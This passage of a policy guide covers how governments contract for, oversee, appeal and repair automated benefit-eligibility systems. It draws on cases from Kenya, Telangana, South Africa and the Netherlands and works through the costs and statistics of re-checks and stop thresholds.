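Nation's *SHA storm* reports that the National Assembly's health committee asked the attorney-general in September 2024 not to approve the contract, but a month later declared its questions about cost and tendering settled. About a year later, according to Nation's *Fresh questions over Apeiro's role in Sh104bn SHA system*, an MP was still asking how much the consortium had received, and under what authority Apeiro and another private firm were handling claims. His questions establish nothing by themselves, but a contract that lists every subcontractor, with its duties and fees, would have answered most of them.

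In November 2026, High Court Justice Reuben Nyakundi ruled on a surgeon's challenge to the 2 percent fee and declared it unconstitutional because the government had not adequately consulted the public, allAfrica reports. Both houses of parliament had approved the regulations, but Gitonga's *Court declares controversial SHA 2pc health levy unconstitutional* reports that the judge held this could not make up for failing to consult the public about this particular charge. The judge also questioned the basis for the 2 percent rate and whether the fee was meant to be permanent.

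The fee did not stop, however, because the judge suspended his declaration for 120 days, until about late March 2027. Ending the fee at once could have disrupted a platform that hospitals depend on for their claims. During the suspension, the government must consult the public and explain how it calculates any new fee, or the provision lapses. The judge ordered no refunds, since hospitals had paid under a published law and received a service.

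The ruling concerns the fee and leaves the contract in place. If the fee lapses, the ministry may still owe the consortium money and have to find it elsewhere. A buyer can avoid this by making the contract conditional on a lawful source of funds. Then, if a court strikes down the fee, both sides must renegotiate the price or the buyer may leave without a penalty. The judge's caution also shows why the exit clause has to work in practice. By the time he decided the case, no one could switch the platform off quickly without hurting patients.

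### Ready-made terms

The most useful text for a small buyer is the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI, which an expert network supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others, and a ministry in any country can copy them. They cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, explanations and audits, but not payment, liability, intellectual property, acceptance or the governing law. A buyer who attached them to the vendor's standard contract would therefore still lack the terms that matter most when something goes wrong.

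The other two documents guide the purchase but do not supply a contract. The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, wrote its guide for officials who run tenders. The guide suits a ministry whose procurement staff have never bought AI. IEEE 3119, a standard that an international engineers' association published in 2025, sets out a more detailed process, from defining the problem through assessing vendors to monitoring the contract. An agency with a permanent purchasing team could adopt the standard, but a ministry with one procurement officer would do better to use only its questions about vendors.

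The EU AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems in Europe to manage risks, document how the system works, build in automatic logs, write instructions for users, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. The high-risk list includes systems that decide who is eligible for public benefits and systems that price health insurance for individuals, but not most tools for tax administration. The EU has postponed the start of these duties for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

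The EU AI Act gives a ministry in Lusaka or Dhaka no rights. But a vendor that sells the same product in Europe will have to prepare the act's compliance documents anyway, so giving the ministry a copy takes almost no extra work, and the ministry can write the request into the contract now. For most benefits systems, the act lets the company assess its own compliance, so the ministry should not treat these documents as an outside audit.

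### When the buyer is weak

These requirements may seem to assume that vendors are afraid of losing the buyer. A poor country's ministry may have only one bidder, which may offer its standard terms or nothing. Strict terms can scare off small local firms and leave only the large foreign one. And a ministry that lacks the staff to test a system probably also lacks the staff to enforce a contract, in which case the vendor can ignore the protections in it.

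Much of this is true, and it is a good argument against long contracts. It is a weaker argument against terms that work without legal action. A ministry that has withheld $160,000 does not need to sue. If the vendor thinks it has earned the money, it has to bring the case. A monthly copy of the data protects the ministry even if no lawyer reads the clause requiring it, as long as a clerk opens the file and checks that it isn't empty.

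Buying together gives small countries more bargaining power. Countries in the Americas have bought vaccines through a shared fund since the late 1970s. If ten ministries each want a $400,000 system, a vendor stands to lose $4 million by refusing their terms, and splitting $60,000 of legal work costs each ministry $6,000. The drawbacks are delay and the danger that all ten come to depend on one company. The ministries can reduce that danger by agreeing on terms and prices with two vendors and letting each country choose between them after a local test.

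Donors can also insist on terms that a ministry could not win alone, by refusing to fund a contract that lacks them. But a donor may want a launch before its own budget year ends, and it may withdraw its money, as the United States did with health funding in Kenya in 2025. The ministry should therefore sign the contract itself and control the accounts and passwords. It should also ask the donor to set aside money at the start for re-checks.

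Even a ministry with no allies can hold to a short list:

1. The ministry owns its data and receives a complete, usable copy every month.
2. The ministry and the national auditor may see the logs and test the version in use.
3. The vendor changes nothing without notice, and the ministry may switch the system off at any time without a penalty.
4. No fee depends on how many people lose a benefit or pay more, and part of the fee depends on random re-checks.
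5. The ministry may leave, and may build or buy a replacement.

To get these five terms, the government can give up ownership of the code, a high limit on damages, and even the right to have disputes heard locally if it is holding enough of the vendor's money. It can drop the fourth for a tool that only drafts letters.

A large AI company will not negotiate even these five terms with a small ministry that rents its language model. But the ministry usually contracts with a local firm that builds the chatbot on top of the model, and that firm can accept the terms and ensure the chatbot can also run on a competitor's model. If no vendor will accept the terms for a system that can cost people their income, the ministry should keep its caseworkers or use a formula short enough to run in its own spreadsheet.

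## Notices, human review and appeals

A well-tested system under a strict contract will still flag some people wrongly. Whether they lose their income depends on what the ministry does between the flag and the final decision. A safe order is:

1. The ministry sends a notice that names the fact it relied on.
2. The claimant has time to answer, and payment continues meanwhile.
3. An officer with the time and power to disagree with the software reads the file and decides.
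4. If the officer stops the payment, the claimant can appeal to someone outside that office, who can consider new evidence.

Suppose record linkage software has matched Fatima Begum, who receives a widow's pension, with a car owner called F. Begum. A letter saying only that she no longer meets the conditions gives her nothing to answer. A better one would read:

> The vehicle register lists a car, number ending 471, under the name F. Begum, born in 1961. We think this may be you. If it is not, tell us by 31 March by free call or text, at any benefits office, or through your village helper. You do not need to bring papers. We will keep paying you until an officer has decided.

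The letter gives only the end of the number plate because the car may well belong to a stranger.

The table shows what each stage would cost the benefits ministry in the running example. The ministry's system flags 67,000 people, 49,000 of them wrongly, and the benefit is $20 a month.

| Stage | Cost | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | $67,000, at $1 each | One phone call can end a false match | It warns people who are cheating |
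| A month to answer, with payment continuing | $360,000 paid to ineligible people | Entitled people keep $980,000 | The ministry may never recover the $360,000 |
| Review by an officer | 33,500 hours at half an hour each, or about 20 people for a year | It protects people who never answer | It is slow, and officers may just agree with the software |
| Independent appeal | At least 56 officers for a month, if a fifth of the wrongly flagged people appeal | It can correct the officer as well as the software | It helps only those who appeal |

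Human review is expensive, so a ministry might prefer to stop payments at once and let appeals correct the mistakes. This saves money mainly because most people whose payments are wrongly stopped will not appeal.

Paying people during the appeal itself is harder to justify, because someone who is plainly ineligible could appeal to collect a few more months of benefits. The ministry can limit these payments by continuing them only for people who appeal within two weeks, and by deciding their cases within a month. An appeal with no chance of success then costs about $20 in benefits.

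### Samagra Vedika

The Indian state of Telangana did not give notice in its checks on food security cards, which let poor families buy rice for as little as one rupee a kilogram when the market price is about 40. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how the state began checking these families in 2016 with Samagra Vedika, a system it had first used for police work. The system draws on up to 30 government databases to build a profile of each of the state's roughly 30 million residents. A family cannot have a card if it owns a car or a shop, has a member with a regular job, or has an income above a limit.

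The databases share no identity number, so the system relies on record linkage software from the company Posidex. Amnesty International (2024) never obtained the code, but says such software normally cleans the records, groups similar ones, scores pairs within each group and gathers the linked records into one profile. In Telangana, the software appears to compare names, addresses, birth dates, phone numbers and fathers' names. Only the name and address are in every database, so some matches may rest on those two alone.

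Very small error rates matter here because the software makes so many comparisons. Suppose the sorting stage leaves each of a million claimants with 200 car owners who might be the same person, which makes 200 million comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two strangers in one of every 10,000 comparisons, it produces 20,000 false matches, and its vendor could still advertise 99.99 percent accuracy. Grouping can then spread a mistake. If the software links a rickshaw puller to a clerk and the clerk to a car owner, all three may end up in one profile that wrongly shows the rickshaw puller as owning a car.

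Amnesty International notes that a state that has paid for such a system needs to show savings, which gives it a reason to set a low cut-off for a match, even though this wrongly links more records belonging to different people. In its presentation to the World Bank, the state discussed savings first and false accusations much later.

Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw in Hyderabad, the state capital. The software confused him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. The state had cancelled the family's card in 2016, then left their renewal application undecided for four years and refused it in 2021 because of the car. Ali was dying of cancer at the time. His wife, Bismillah Bee, traced the car's registration number and its real owner with the help of a local charity. Officials accepted that the software was wrong but refused her again, saying the family earned too much, which the reporters say was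 also untrue. She still had no card in January 2024.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards, including Bee's, and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. The software cannot have caused all of these decisions, because the state adopted it only in 2016.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system to the reporters. He said the old home visits had depended on officials' discretion, which was opaque and led to corruption. He also said departments had tested the new system on samples and found it very accurate. The government has said that the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and that it has corrected most of these mistakes.

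The state could have sent notices and still used the software to limit inspectors' discretion. Corruption matters, because an inspector who sells cards also takes food from the poor, but notices would have made bribery harder. A family that knows the official reason for a refusal can tell when an inspector has invented another. The software did not end the corruption either. Maher Bee, whose family also lost its claim over a car it did not own, told the reporters that she now buys the scheme's rice from dealers who divert it and charge more than three times the official price. Ranjan's claim that the system is transparent is also hard to accept, since his department refused to release the code or even the format of the data.

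### The court-ordered re-check

In April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to make field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 instruction from the central government. The case concerned about 1.9 million cards, cancelled without giving their holders a chance to be heard. Chowdhury (2022) reports in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* that the judges thought the state should have made the checks before cancelling the cards. According to The News Minute, the families' lawyer said that people who lost their cards had been left to apply for new ones.

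The state received 491,899 applications for verification. By July 2022 it had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent. These figures do not support the Pulitzer Center reporters' conclusion that at least 7.5 percent of the cancellations were wrong, because about three quarters of the families never applied and they may have differed from those who did. Some probably knew that they owned a car and would fail. Others may have died, moved away or never heard about the re-check, and these could include many of the poorest.

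Even among the applicants, the outcome of an application does not prove whether the cancellation was a mistake. A family approved in 2022 could have sold its car or lost its income since the cancellation, and Bee's second refusal shows that a family could be refused even if its cancellation was wrong. If the state had kept approving applications at the same rate, about 37,000 families would have regained their cards, or 2 percent of those who lost them. Applying that rate to all 1.9 million families who lost cards gives about 143,000. The true number of errors could lie outside that range.

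The state's own figure is still a concern. If just 5 percent of the 1.9 million cancellations were based on a car or house wrongly linked to a family, 95,000 families lost their cards because of that error.

Winning in court did not lead quickly to a ration card. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that two of the women who had sued were eligible, but The Reporters' Collective reports that they had to wait until the state next issued cards. The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that when the state invited applications in January 2024, it was using the same software to check them. The South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025) reports that the state began handing out more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025. A family that lost its card in 2016 could therefore have waited nine years.

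### Who has to prove what

Bee had to prove that her husband did not own a car, although the government kept the vehicle register. An official could have compared the addresses in a few minutes. Australia's Robodebt scheme placed a similar burden on people by asking them for payslips that were years old.

It would be fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever can obtain the evidence more easily. The ministry should prove anything that depends on its own databases. The claimant can reasonably be asked to explain facts that only she knows, such as why her brother sent her money last month. The Reporters' Collective found that another government database, in the state of Haryana, listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. An official could have settled most of those cases with a home visit.

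Who has to prove what should also depend on whether the person already receives the benefit. A first-time applicant normally has to show that she qualifies. When a ministry wants to take away a benefit, it should have to show that something has changed or that it granted the benefit by mistake.

The main objection to making an office prove everything is that people who earn cash can hide it, so the office will lose to anyone who keeps no records. This is a good reason to let officers ask questions and draw conclusions from evasive answers, but not to demand documents that honest people in informal work never receive. If a street vendor says she earns $40 a month, the officer should treat her statement as evidence and weigh it against the rest of the file.

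A claimant like Bee, who peels garlic for a living, also cannot be expected to prove that the software itself is faulty. Amnesty International spent a year planning to test Posidex's general matching product with invented records, but had to give up because access cost too much.

### Whether officers correct the software

In Telangana, officers made the final decision and could reject the software's answer. They had to give reasons and evidence to reject it, but not to accept it. Suppose accepting takes five minutes, rejecting takes two hours, and a manager expects 20 files a day. An officer who rejects the software's answer twice has used up half the day. The officer will also get the blame if a family turns out to own a car after all.

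Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that should have made them doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had recently made them alert to discrimination.

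These results do not show that officials catch mistakes, because someone who trusts a computer no more than they trust a human expert may still trust both too much.

A real fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test. Staff on a child-protection hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the system showed them some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history.

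A newer experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), was less encouraging. In it, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the hotline staff had useful information that the score lacked. But extra information isn't always enough. The Nigerian health workers who used GPT-4 had seen their patients and still chose among its suggestions only slightly better than chance. A ministry should therefore measure how often its own officers catch errors. It can create 50 fictitious claimants with false matches and mix their files in with the real ones. If officers catch 30 of them, review is missing 40 percent of the errors. At that rate, 19,600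 of the 49,000 wrongly flagged people in the running example would lose their payments even though an officer had reviewed every case.

The ministry can also make accepting and rejecting a flag equally easy by asking the officer for one sentence of reasons either way. To deal with the corruption that worried Telangana, a second officer can re-examine a few randomly chosen files, including both accepted and rejected flags.

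### South Africa's relief grant

Since 2020 South Africa has paid the Social Relief of Distress grant to adults with little or no income. It is now worth 370 rand a month, and about 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). They have to apply online. Software then checks each applicant against government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and checks their bank account every month. If more than 624 rand has come in, the person is refused, whatever the money was for. A woman whose sister sends her 700 rand for a nephew's school shoes would lose that month's grant.

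Two campaign groups challenged these rules, and in January 2025 the judge struck many of them down in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. The state still expected applicants to correct their own entries, which the judge called absurd because the databases belong to the government. He ruled that only regular income and regular support that a person has a legal right to can be counted, so the money for the shoes would not count.

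The appeal rules were the weakest part of the scheme. An applicant could appeal to an independent tribunal but could not submit evidence that had been missing from the original application. The woman with the shoe money, for example, could not send the tribunal a letter from her sister. Even an independent tribunal may repeat the software's error, because it has the same data. In court the state argued that appeals would correct wrongful refusals, but conceded that the appeal process was too narrow to do so. Twala deleted the word "not" from the rule, so that applicants may submit new evidence, and ordered the government to accept applications at its offices too.

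The state appealed. allAfrica reports that Twala himself gave permission in March 2025 because the case was complex and serious. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends an order of this kind, and the bank checks have continued. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November.

GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the state's lawyers told the hearing that its system handles about 15 million people a month and that human processing would bring "administrative paralysis". Their concern is reasonable, since deciding 15 million cases in a month would take about 85,000 officers at eight cases a day each. The campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that the ruling only gives people who cannot apply online another way to apply. That is true of applications, but Twala also struck down the database and bank checks.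 Without those checks, the agency would have little to go on except what applicants say about themselves. A narrower remedy would let the software keep checking deposits but have it ask the applicant about a large one before refusing the grant.

According to Brickhill, the present system receives a million appeals a month and 99 percent of them fail, which he called a red flag (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). An appeal that consults the same databases and accepts no new evidence will nearly always produce the same answer, so the failure rate is better evidence of how the procedure works than of whether appellants are eligible. Most of them could still be ineligible.

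Brickhill also said that the databases may wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. The court papers contain a similar estimate from 2021, when researchers calculated that the checks were rejecting about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. They based this on the age of the unemployment data and the rate at which people change jobs, and did not investigate individual cases. The rules have also changed since then, so the estimate is good evidence of a large problem but not of its present size.

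The Global Center on AI Governance, an outside group, asked the appeal court to require individual reasons that the applicant can understand. If the court agrees, a notice like the one to Fatima Begum could become a legal requirement in South Africa.

### The argument that the poor will appeal

David Khaoya, an early developer of Kenya's premium formula, told Africa Uncensored that the government accepted overcharging poor families because they could appeal, whereas rich families would never report paying too little.

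He is right about the rich. The rest of the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Poor families know that their premium is wrong.
2. They can afford to appeal, and do.
3. Whoever hears the appeal can recognise the error and correct it.
4. The correction arrives before the family suffers serious harm.

Families usually know when they cannot pay, but they may not know when the formula has made a mistake. Kenya's published formula didn't list the household facts it used. If a mother in Murang'a doesn't know that her radio counts, she cannot object that the formula gives it too much weight.

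The evidence on whether people appeal is mixed. In South Africa, very many do. If 8.5 million of the 15 million people in the system receive the grant, a million appeals a month would mean that up to 15 percent of the others appeal. Khaoya is right that many poor people will complain, especially when complaining is free. But in Telangana, only about a quarter of the families who had lost their cards applied for the re-check, even though the Supreme Court had ordered it. Neither figure shows whether the poorest were among those who appealed or applied.

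The third premise looks weakest. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant and tried the authority's automated appeal line. Lighthouse Reports (2026) found that the line turned her down without giving a reason. One case cannot show how the line treats everybody, but South Africa's 99 percent figure is further evidence against the premise.

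People also consider their chance of winning before they appeal. The Murang'a family in the earlier example pays 206 shillings a month too much, or 2,472 a year. Suppose an appeal costs them 600 shillings in bus fares and a lost day's work. Appealing is worthwhile if they have at least a one-in-four chance of winning. If the chance is one in a hundred, the appeal gains them only about 25 shillings on average before those costs, so a sensible family won't appeal. An office that rejects almost every appeal will eventually receive fewer of them, and may wrongly conclude that the premiums have become fairer.

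The fourth premise fails whenever someone falls ill before their appeal is decided. Hospitals may turn away people who have not paid, and a refund six months later does not make up for the treatment they missed.

Khaoya's argument would be much stronger if Kenya charged the legal minimum while an appeal was pending, showed each family the facts behind its premium, and had a person decide the appeal. Even then, the government could find undercharged rich families more easily than poor families can fight an overcharge, because the rich own land and cars that appear in official registers. It would be fairer to set premiums low where the formula's estimate is uncertain and have inspectors look for undercharged rich families than to set premiums high and wait for poor families to complain.

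### People without phones, literacy or the official language

The people most likely to need an appeal often have the most trouble making one. Amnesty International points out that the same name is spelled differently across Telangana's many languages and dialects, which makes matching harder. A claimant who speaks a minority language may therefore be more likely to receive a notice and less able to read it.

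South Africa's government told the High Court that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or, in rural areas, their chief. Judge Twala rejected this, noting that some people cannot use a computer and that remote areas may have no signal. On appeal, the state's lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks in government offices, but Brickhill replied that only some offices had them, as part of a pilot.

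A ministry can reach many of these people cheaply. A recorded voice message in the claimant's own language works on a basic phone, and the claimant can ask an officer to ring back by leaving a missed call, which costs the claimant nothing. The ministry should ask each claimant at registration which language to use. It should not treat silence as an admission, so if nobody answers the message, someone has to go to the house before an officer stops the payment.

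Local helpers could help families object to a premium they can't pay. Kenya already has about 100,000 community health promoters, government volunteers who provide basic care. One of them, whom Africa Uncensored calls Grace, helps dozens of people a week answer the questions that determine their premium. She is in the family's home when the result appears and can often see at once that they can't pay it. If the form had a button for objecting, she could use it then and there, and attach a photograph of the house if the family agreed.

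A helper who only reads out a notice and records the answer might cost $2 a household, compared with $15 for a full income check. If half the 67,000 flagged people don't respond to a call, visiting those 33,500 would cost $67,000, far less than the $980,000 a month at stake for those who are entitled.

Helpers also bring back some of the local power that Telangana wanted to remove. A helper may demand money, favour relatives or tell the neighbours what is in the notice. The ministry should pay helpers a fixed amount per visit, whatever the outcome, and give the family a receipt with a phone number to call if the helper asks for a fee. Helpers should never hold anyone's bank card or PIN. Families should also be able to ask for a different helper, because in a small village the first one may be the person they are complaining about.

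### Staffing an appeals office

In the running example, if a fifth of the 49,000 wrongly flagged people appeal, the ministry will receive 9,800 cases. An officer who handles eight cases a day can handle 176 in a month of 22 working days, so the ministry would need about 56 officers to clear the appeals in a month. At $600 a month per officer, this would cost $33,600, or about $3.40 a case. Each successful appeal saves an entitled person $240 a year.

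The real number would be higher, because some of the 18,000 ineligible people would appeal too. If a tenth of them did, the office would need 66 officers. With only ten, hearing all the appeals would take more than six months, and people at the end of the queue would lose over $120 each if the ministry had stopped their payments.

Few ministries can find 66 trained officers for a single month. Sending the notices in twelve monthly batches spreads the same work over a year, so five or six permanent officers can keep up. The ministry can then limit each month's notices to the number the appeals office can handle. Finance officials may dislike this, since some ineligible people will keep receiving money for up to a year longer.

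Making appeals easier also raises the office's costs. If helpers and voice messages led every wrongly flagged person to appeal, the office would need 278 officers to clear the cases in a month. Reducing wrongful flags is far cheaper. Under the stricter setting the vendor offered after the silent trial, the system wrongly flags 1,960 people, and 11 officers could hear all their appeals in a month.

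If only a fifth of the people wrongly flagged under the loose setting appeal, the other 39,200 stay flagged, even if the office decides every appeal correctly. If the ministry has stopped their payments, together they lose $784,000 a month. The ministry will find them only by checking cases nobody has complained about.

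## Watching for errors, stopping the system and repairing harm

Complaints are a poor guide to how many people a system has harmed, so a ministry that wants to find unreported errors has to look for them. India's subsidised food programme serves hundreds of millions of people, and researchers estimate that about a third of the food does not reach the people it is meant for. Yet Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, note that the authorities registered only 8,292 complaints about the programme between 2012 and 2016.

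### Finding errors nobody reports

The most reliable way to find errors is a random re-check. Each month someone outside the benefits office picks a random sample of the payments the ministry has stopped, and staff investigate each case from scratch, whether or not anyone has complained. In the running example, the strict setting flags about 1,160 people a month if the ministry spreads its notices over the year. If officers reject some of those flags and stop about 1,000 payments, re-checking 200 of the stopped payments at $15 a visit costs $3,000 a month. The ministry should also re-check a few rejected first-time applications, because those people don't appear among the stopped payments.

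Complaint counts cost almost nothing to collect but are easy to misread. Suppose two districts each stop 50 payments in a month, and 15 people complain in one and nobody in the other. The first district may have more errors, or it may have a local radio station that reads out the complaints number. In the second, the telephone line may be broken. Both districts deserve a few extra re-checks. A sudden change within one district is more informative, such as a rise from 3 complaints to 15 in the month after its clerks digitised their files.

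The ministry can also compare each month's output with the previous month's, especially after a vendor update, which the contract should require the vendor to announce. After an update, it runs the old and new versions on the same files and compares the names as well as the totals. If the old version flags 1,160 people and the new one flags 1,180, but only 700 people are on both lists, the new version has dropped 460 people and added 480. A clerk who reads 30 of the added files may find that most come from one district where people write the family name first. The monthly comparison is useful even without an update, because another agency may have changed the data it sends.

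### Phoning the people who should have been paid

A fourth method is to phone a random sample of claimants and ask what happened. Muralidharan and colleagues tested this on a very large scale in Telangana, in a programme unrelated to the state's record linkage software. In May 2018 the state began giving 5.7 million farmers paper cheques worth 4,000 rupees an acre, about $900 million in total. Its 498 agricultural officers, most of whom covered one subdistrict each, organised the handover village by village.

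The researchers chose 122 of these officers at random. The state's commissioner of agriculture told them by video that a call centre would ring farmers in their areas, and that they and their superiors would see the results. The state did not tell the other 376 officers, although about half of those the researchers surveyed had heard of the plan anyway. The call centre tried 46,263 farmers across both groups and completed 22,127 interviews of about four minutes each. It asked whether and when the cheque had come, and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The researchers measured the effect using the banks' records of who had cashed a cheque, so the result does not depend on what farmers said on the phone.

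In the other officers' areas, 83 percent of farmers cashed their cheques. The share was 1.3 percentage points higher where officers expected the calls. As a result, 17,771 more farmers got their money, and the number who got nothing fell by 7.8 percent. The share who cashed their cheques before the monsoon, when they needed to buy seed, rose by 2.4 points. The farmers with the least land gained more than average. The calls cost about $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. Only 61 percent of farmers had a phone number on file, but those without one seem to have gained as much as the rest.

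This effect is small, and achieving it cost very little. Nearly all the cheques had gone out before any officer saw a report, so the improvement came from officers trying harder because they knew someone would measure their work. Monitoring does not have this effect on software, so a benefits ministry can hope for it only among the officers who review flags and the clerks who keep the registers.

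The calls would still give the ministry information. In Telangana, farmers' answers matched bank records 88.6 percent of the time. Muralidharan and colleagues consider that accurate enough to show which officers need prompting, but not to discipline anyone after a single round. A call can usually establish whether a claimant is alive and whether she received a payment or a notice, but not what her household earns, so a worrying answer should lead to a visit. The call centre also tried prerecorded calls that logged answers automatically, but gave them up because they logged so many answers wrongly.

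### Setting a stop threshold

Re-checks protect people only if a bad result leads to action. A stop threshold is an error count, fixed in advance, at which the ministry pauses the system's adverse decisions. Suppose the ministry tolerates wrongful suspensions in 5 percent of cases. A system with exactly that error rate would average ten errors in each month's 200 re-checks, but the number would vary by chance. If the threshold were 11, the ministry would stop this system in 42 percent of months even though it met the standard. The ministry therefore sets the threshold at 17.

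The chance of finding 17 or more wrongful suspensions follows the binomial distribution:

P(17 or more) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 16

Here p is the true share of suspensions that are wrong, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. In Excel, an official can type =1-BINOM.DIST(16,200,0.05,TRUE) and change the 0.05 to try other rates.

| True share of suspensions that are wrong | Chance of a stop in any one month | Chance of a stop within three months |
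|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.4 percent | 7 percent |
| 10 percent | 79 percent | 99 percent |
| 15 percent | 99.8 percent | Practically certain |

If a system wrongly suspends exactly 5 percent, a 2.4 percent chance of a false alarm each month gives a one-in-four chance of at least one in a year, so the ministry should plan for one. A ministry that can do only 50 re-checks a month could stop the system at six errors. It would then have a false alarm in about 4 percent of months and would detect a true error rate of 15 percent in 78 percent of months, so it would usually find a system that bad within two months.

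Stopping the system also costs money, because ineligible people continue to be paid during the stop. If 15 percent of the 1,000 monthly suspensions are wrong and the stop lasts one month, delaying the 850 correct suspensions costs the ministry $17,000. But a wrongful suspension lasts until somebody finds it. If that takes a year, the other 150 people lose a total of $36,000, so stopping does less harm. If only 5 percent are wrong, the figures are $19,000 and $12,000, and continuing does less harm. The two costs are equal at an error rate of 7.7 percent, slightly below the 8.5 percent rate of 17 errors in 200. This calculation treats a dollar lost by a poor family as no worse than a dollar paid to the wrong person, which favours keeping the system running.

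The ministry should look into the causes of errors even when it finds fewer than 17. Three errors with the same cause in a sample of 200 suggest about 15 such errors among the month's 1,000 suspensions.

### Who may stop the system

The authority record gives the power to stop the system to the director of benefits or the deputy on duty, but a minister may still press them not to use it. The budget may already count on the savings, and by stopping the system the government publicly admits that it has been taking money from people entitled to it. Newspapers will blame the minister if a fraud comes to light during the stop, but nobody blames her when a widow loses her pension and doesn't complain. Some of this pressure is legitimate, because an elected minister answers to the public for fraud.

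The ministry can reduce the pressure by making suspensions end automatically on the day the count reaches 17. As with a serious audit finding, the minister can overrule this only in writing, with a copy to the national auditor. The re-check team should not report to anyone whose budget depends on the savings, and it should send its monthly count to the auditor and the director at the same time. Before the system restarts, the vendor must find and repair the cause, and the software must run silently until a fresh sample of cases passes.

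If the software that handles suspensions also produces the monthly payment list, switching all of it off would leave a million people without money. The ministry therefore needs a switch that ends suspensions but leaves payments running, and it should try the switch before launch.

### The fallback procedure

While the AI system is stopped, existing claimants keep their payments and reviews can wait, but new applications still have to be decided. Suppose the ministry receives 4,000 a month and a caseworker needs 45 minutes to decide one by hand. That is 3,000 hours of work a month, or about 22 caseworkers. If the ministry has only 11, it can start with applicants who have no other income and make a provisional payment to anyone still waiting after a month.

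Each district office needs last month's payment list on paper, or on a laptop that works without the network. Without the list, staff may be unable to tell whether someone is an existing claimant. The office also needs numbered receipts, a ledger that clerks can type up later, and application forms with the eligibility rules printed on the back.

Staff who have relied on the software for three years may no longer know how to decide a case, and new staff may never have learned. The re-check team decides 200 cases a month without the software, so rotating caseworkers through that team would keep them in practice. Once a year, one district should also work for a day with the system off. The first attempt will probably reveal a basic problem, such as a form that nobody has reprinted since the rules changed.

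### The order of repair

Suppose the re-checkers find 17 wrongful suspensions, and nine have the same cause. The software had matched people to car owners by name and year of birth, because their files had no identity number. The logs show 400 people whose payments the ministry stopped for that reason. The ministry should then:

1. find everyone affected by the fault from the logs, without waiting for claims;
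2. restore their payments and pay what they have missed;
3. cancel any debt the fault created, and tell whoever is collecting it;
4. compensate people for losses that the missed payments don't cover;
5. correct every database that copied the error.

The first step is essential because many people never make a claim. In Telangana's court-ordered re-check, about three quarters of the families who had lost food cards did not apply.

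The second step will mean paying some people who turn out to be ineligible. But as with other cases under review, making everyone wait would usually withhold more money from people who are entitled to it than this step would pay to people who aren't.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case shows how much it costs to repair harm when a government starts years late. The state pays parents an advance towards childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to score applications for the risk of error, and officials examined those with the highest scores without seeing the reasons for the scores. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory.

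The office used the score to choose which families had to produce their paperwork. If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the office could recover the whole benefit rather than only the amount in doubt, so a missing receipt could leave a family with a ruinous debt. Suppose a mother received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000 and had to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove only €1,500 of that payment, the office could demand the full €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. If the office decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused an ordinary repayment plan.

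Officials selected some of the victims without the model, by investigating whole childcare agencies and treating every parent who used them as a suspect. Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge of the repairs, lists five signs that the office was biased against a parent. They include stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case, asking for far too many documents, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five describe what officials did, so a more accurate model would have sent them fewer innocent parents but would not have changed how they treated the parents they investigated.

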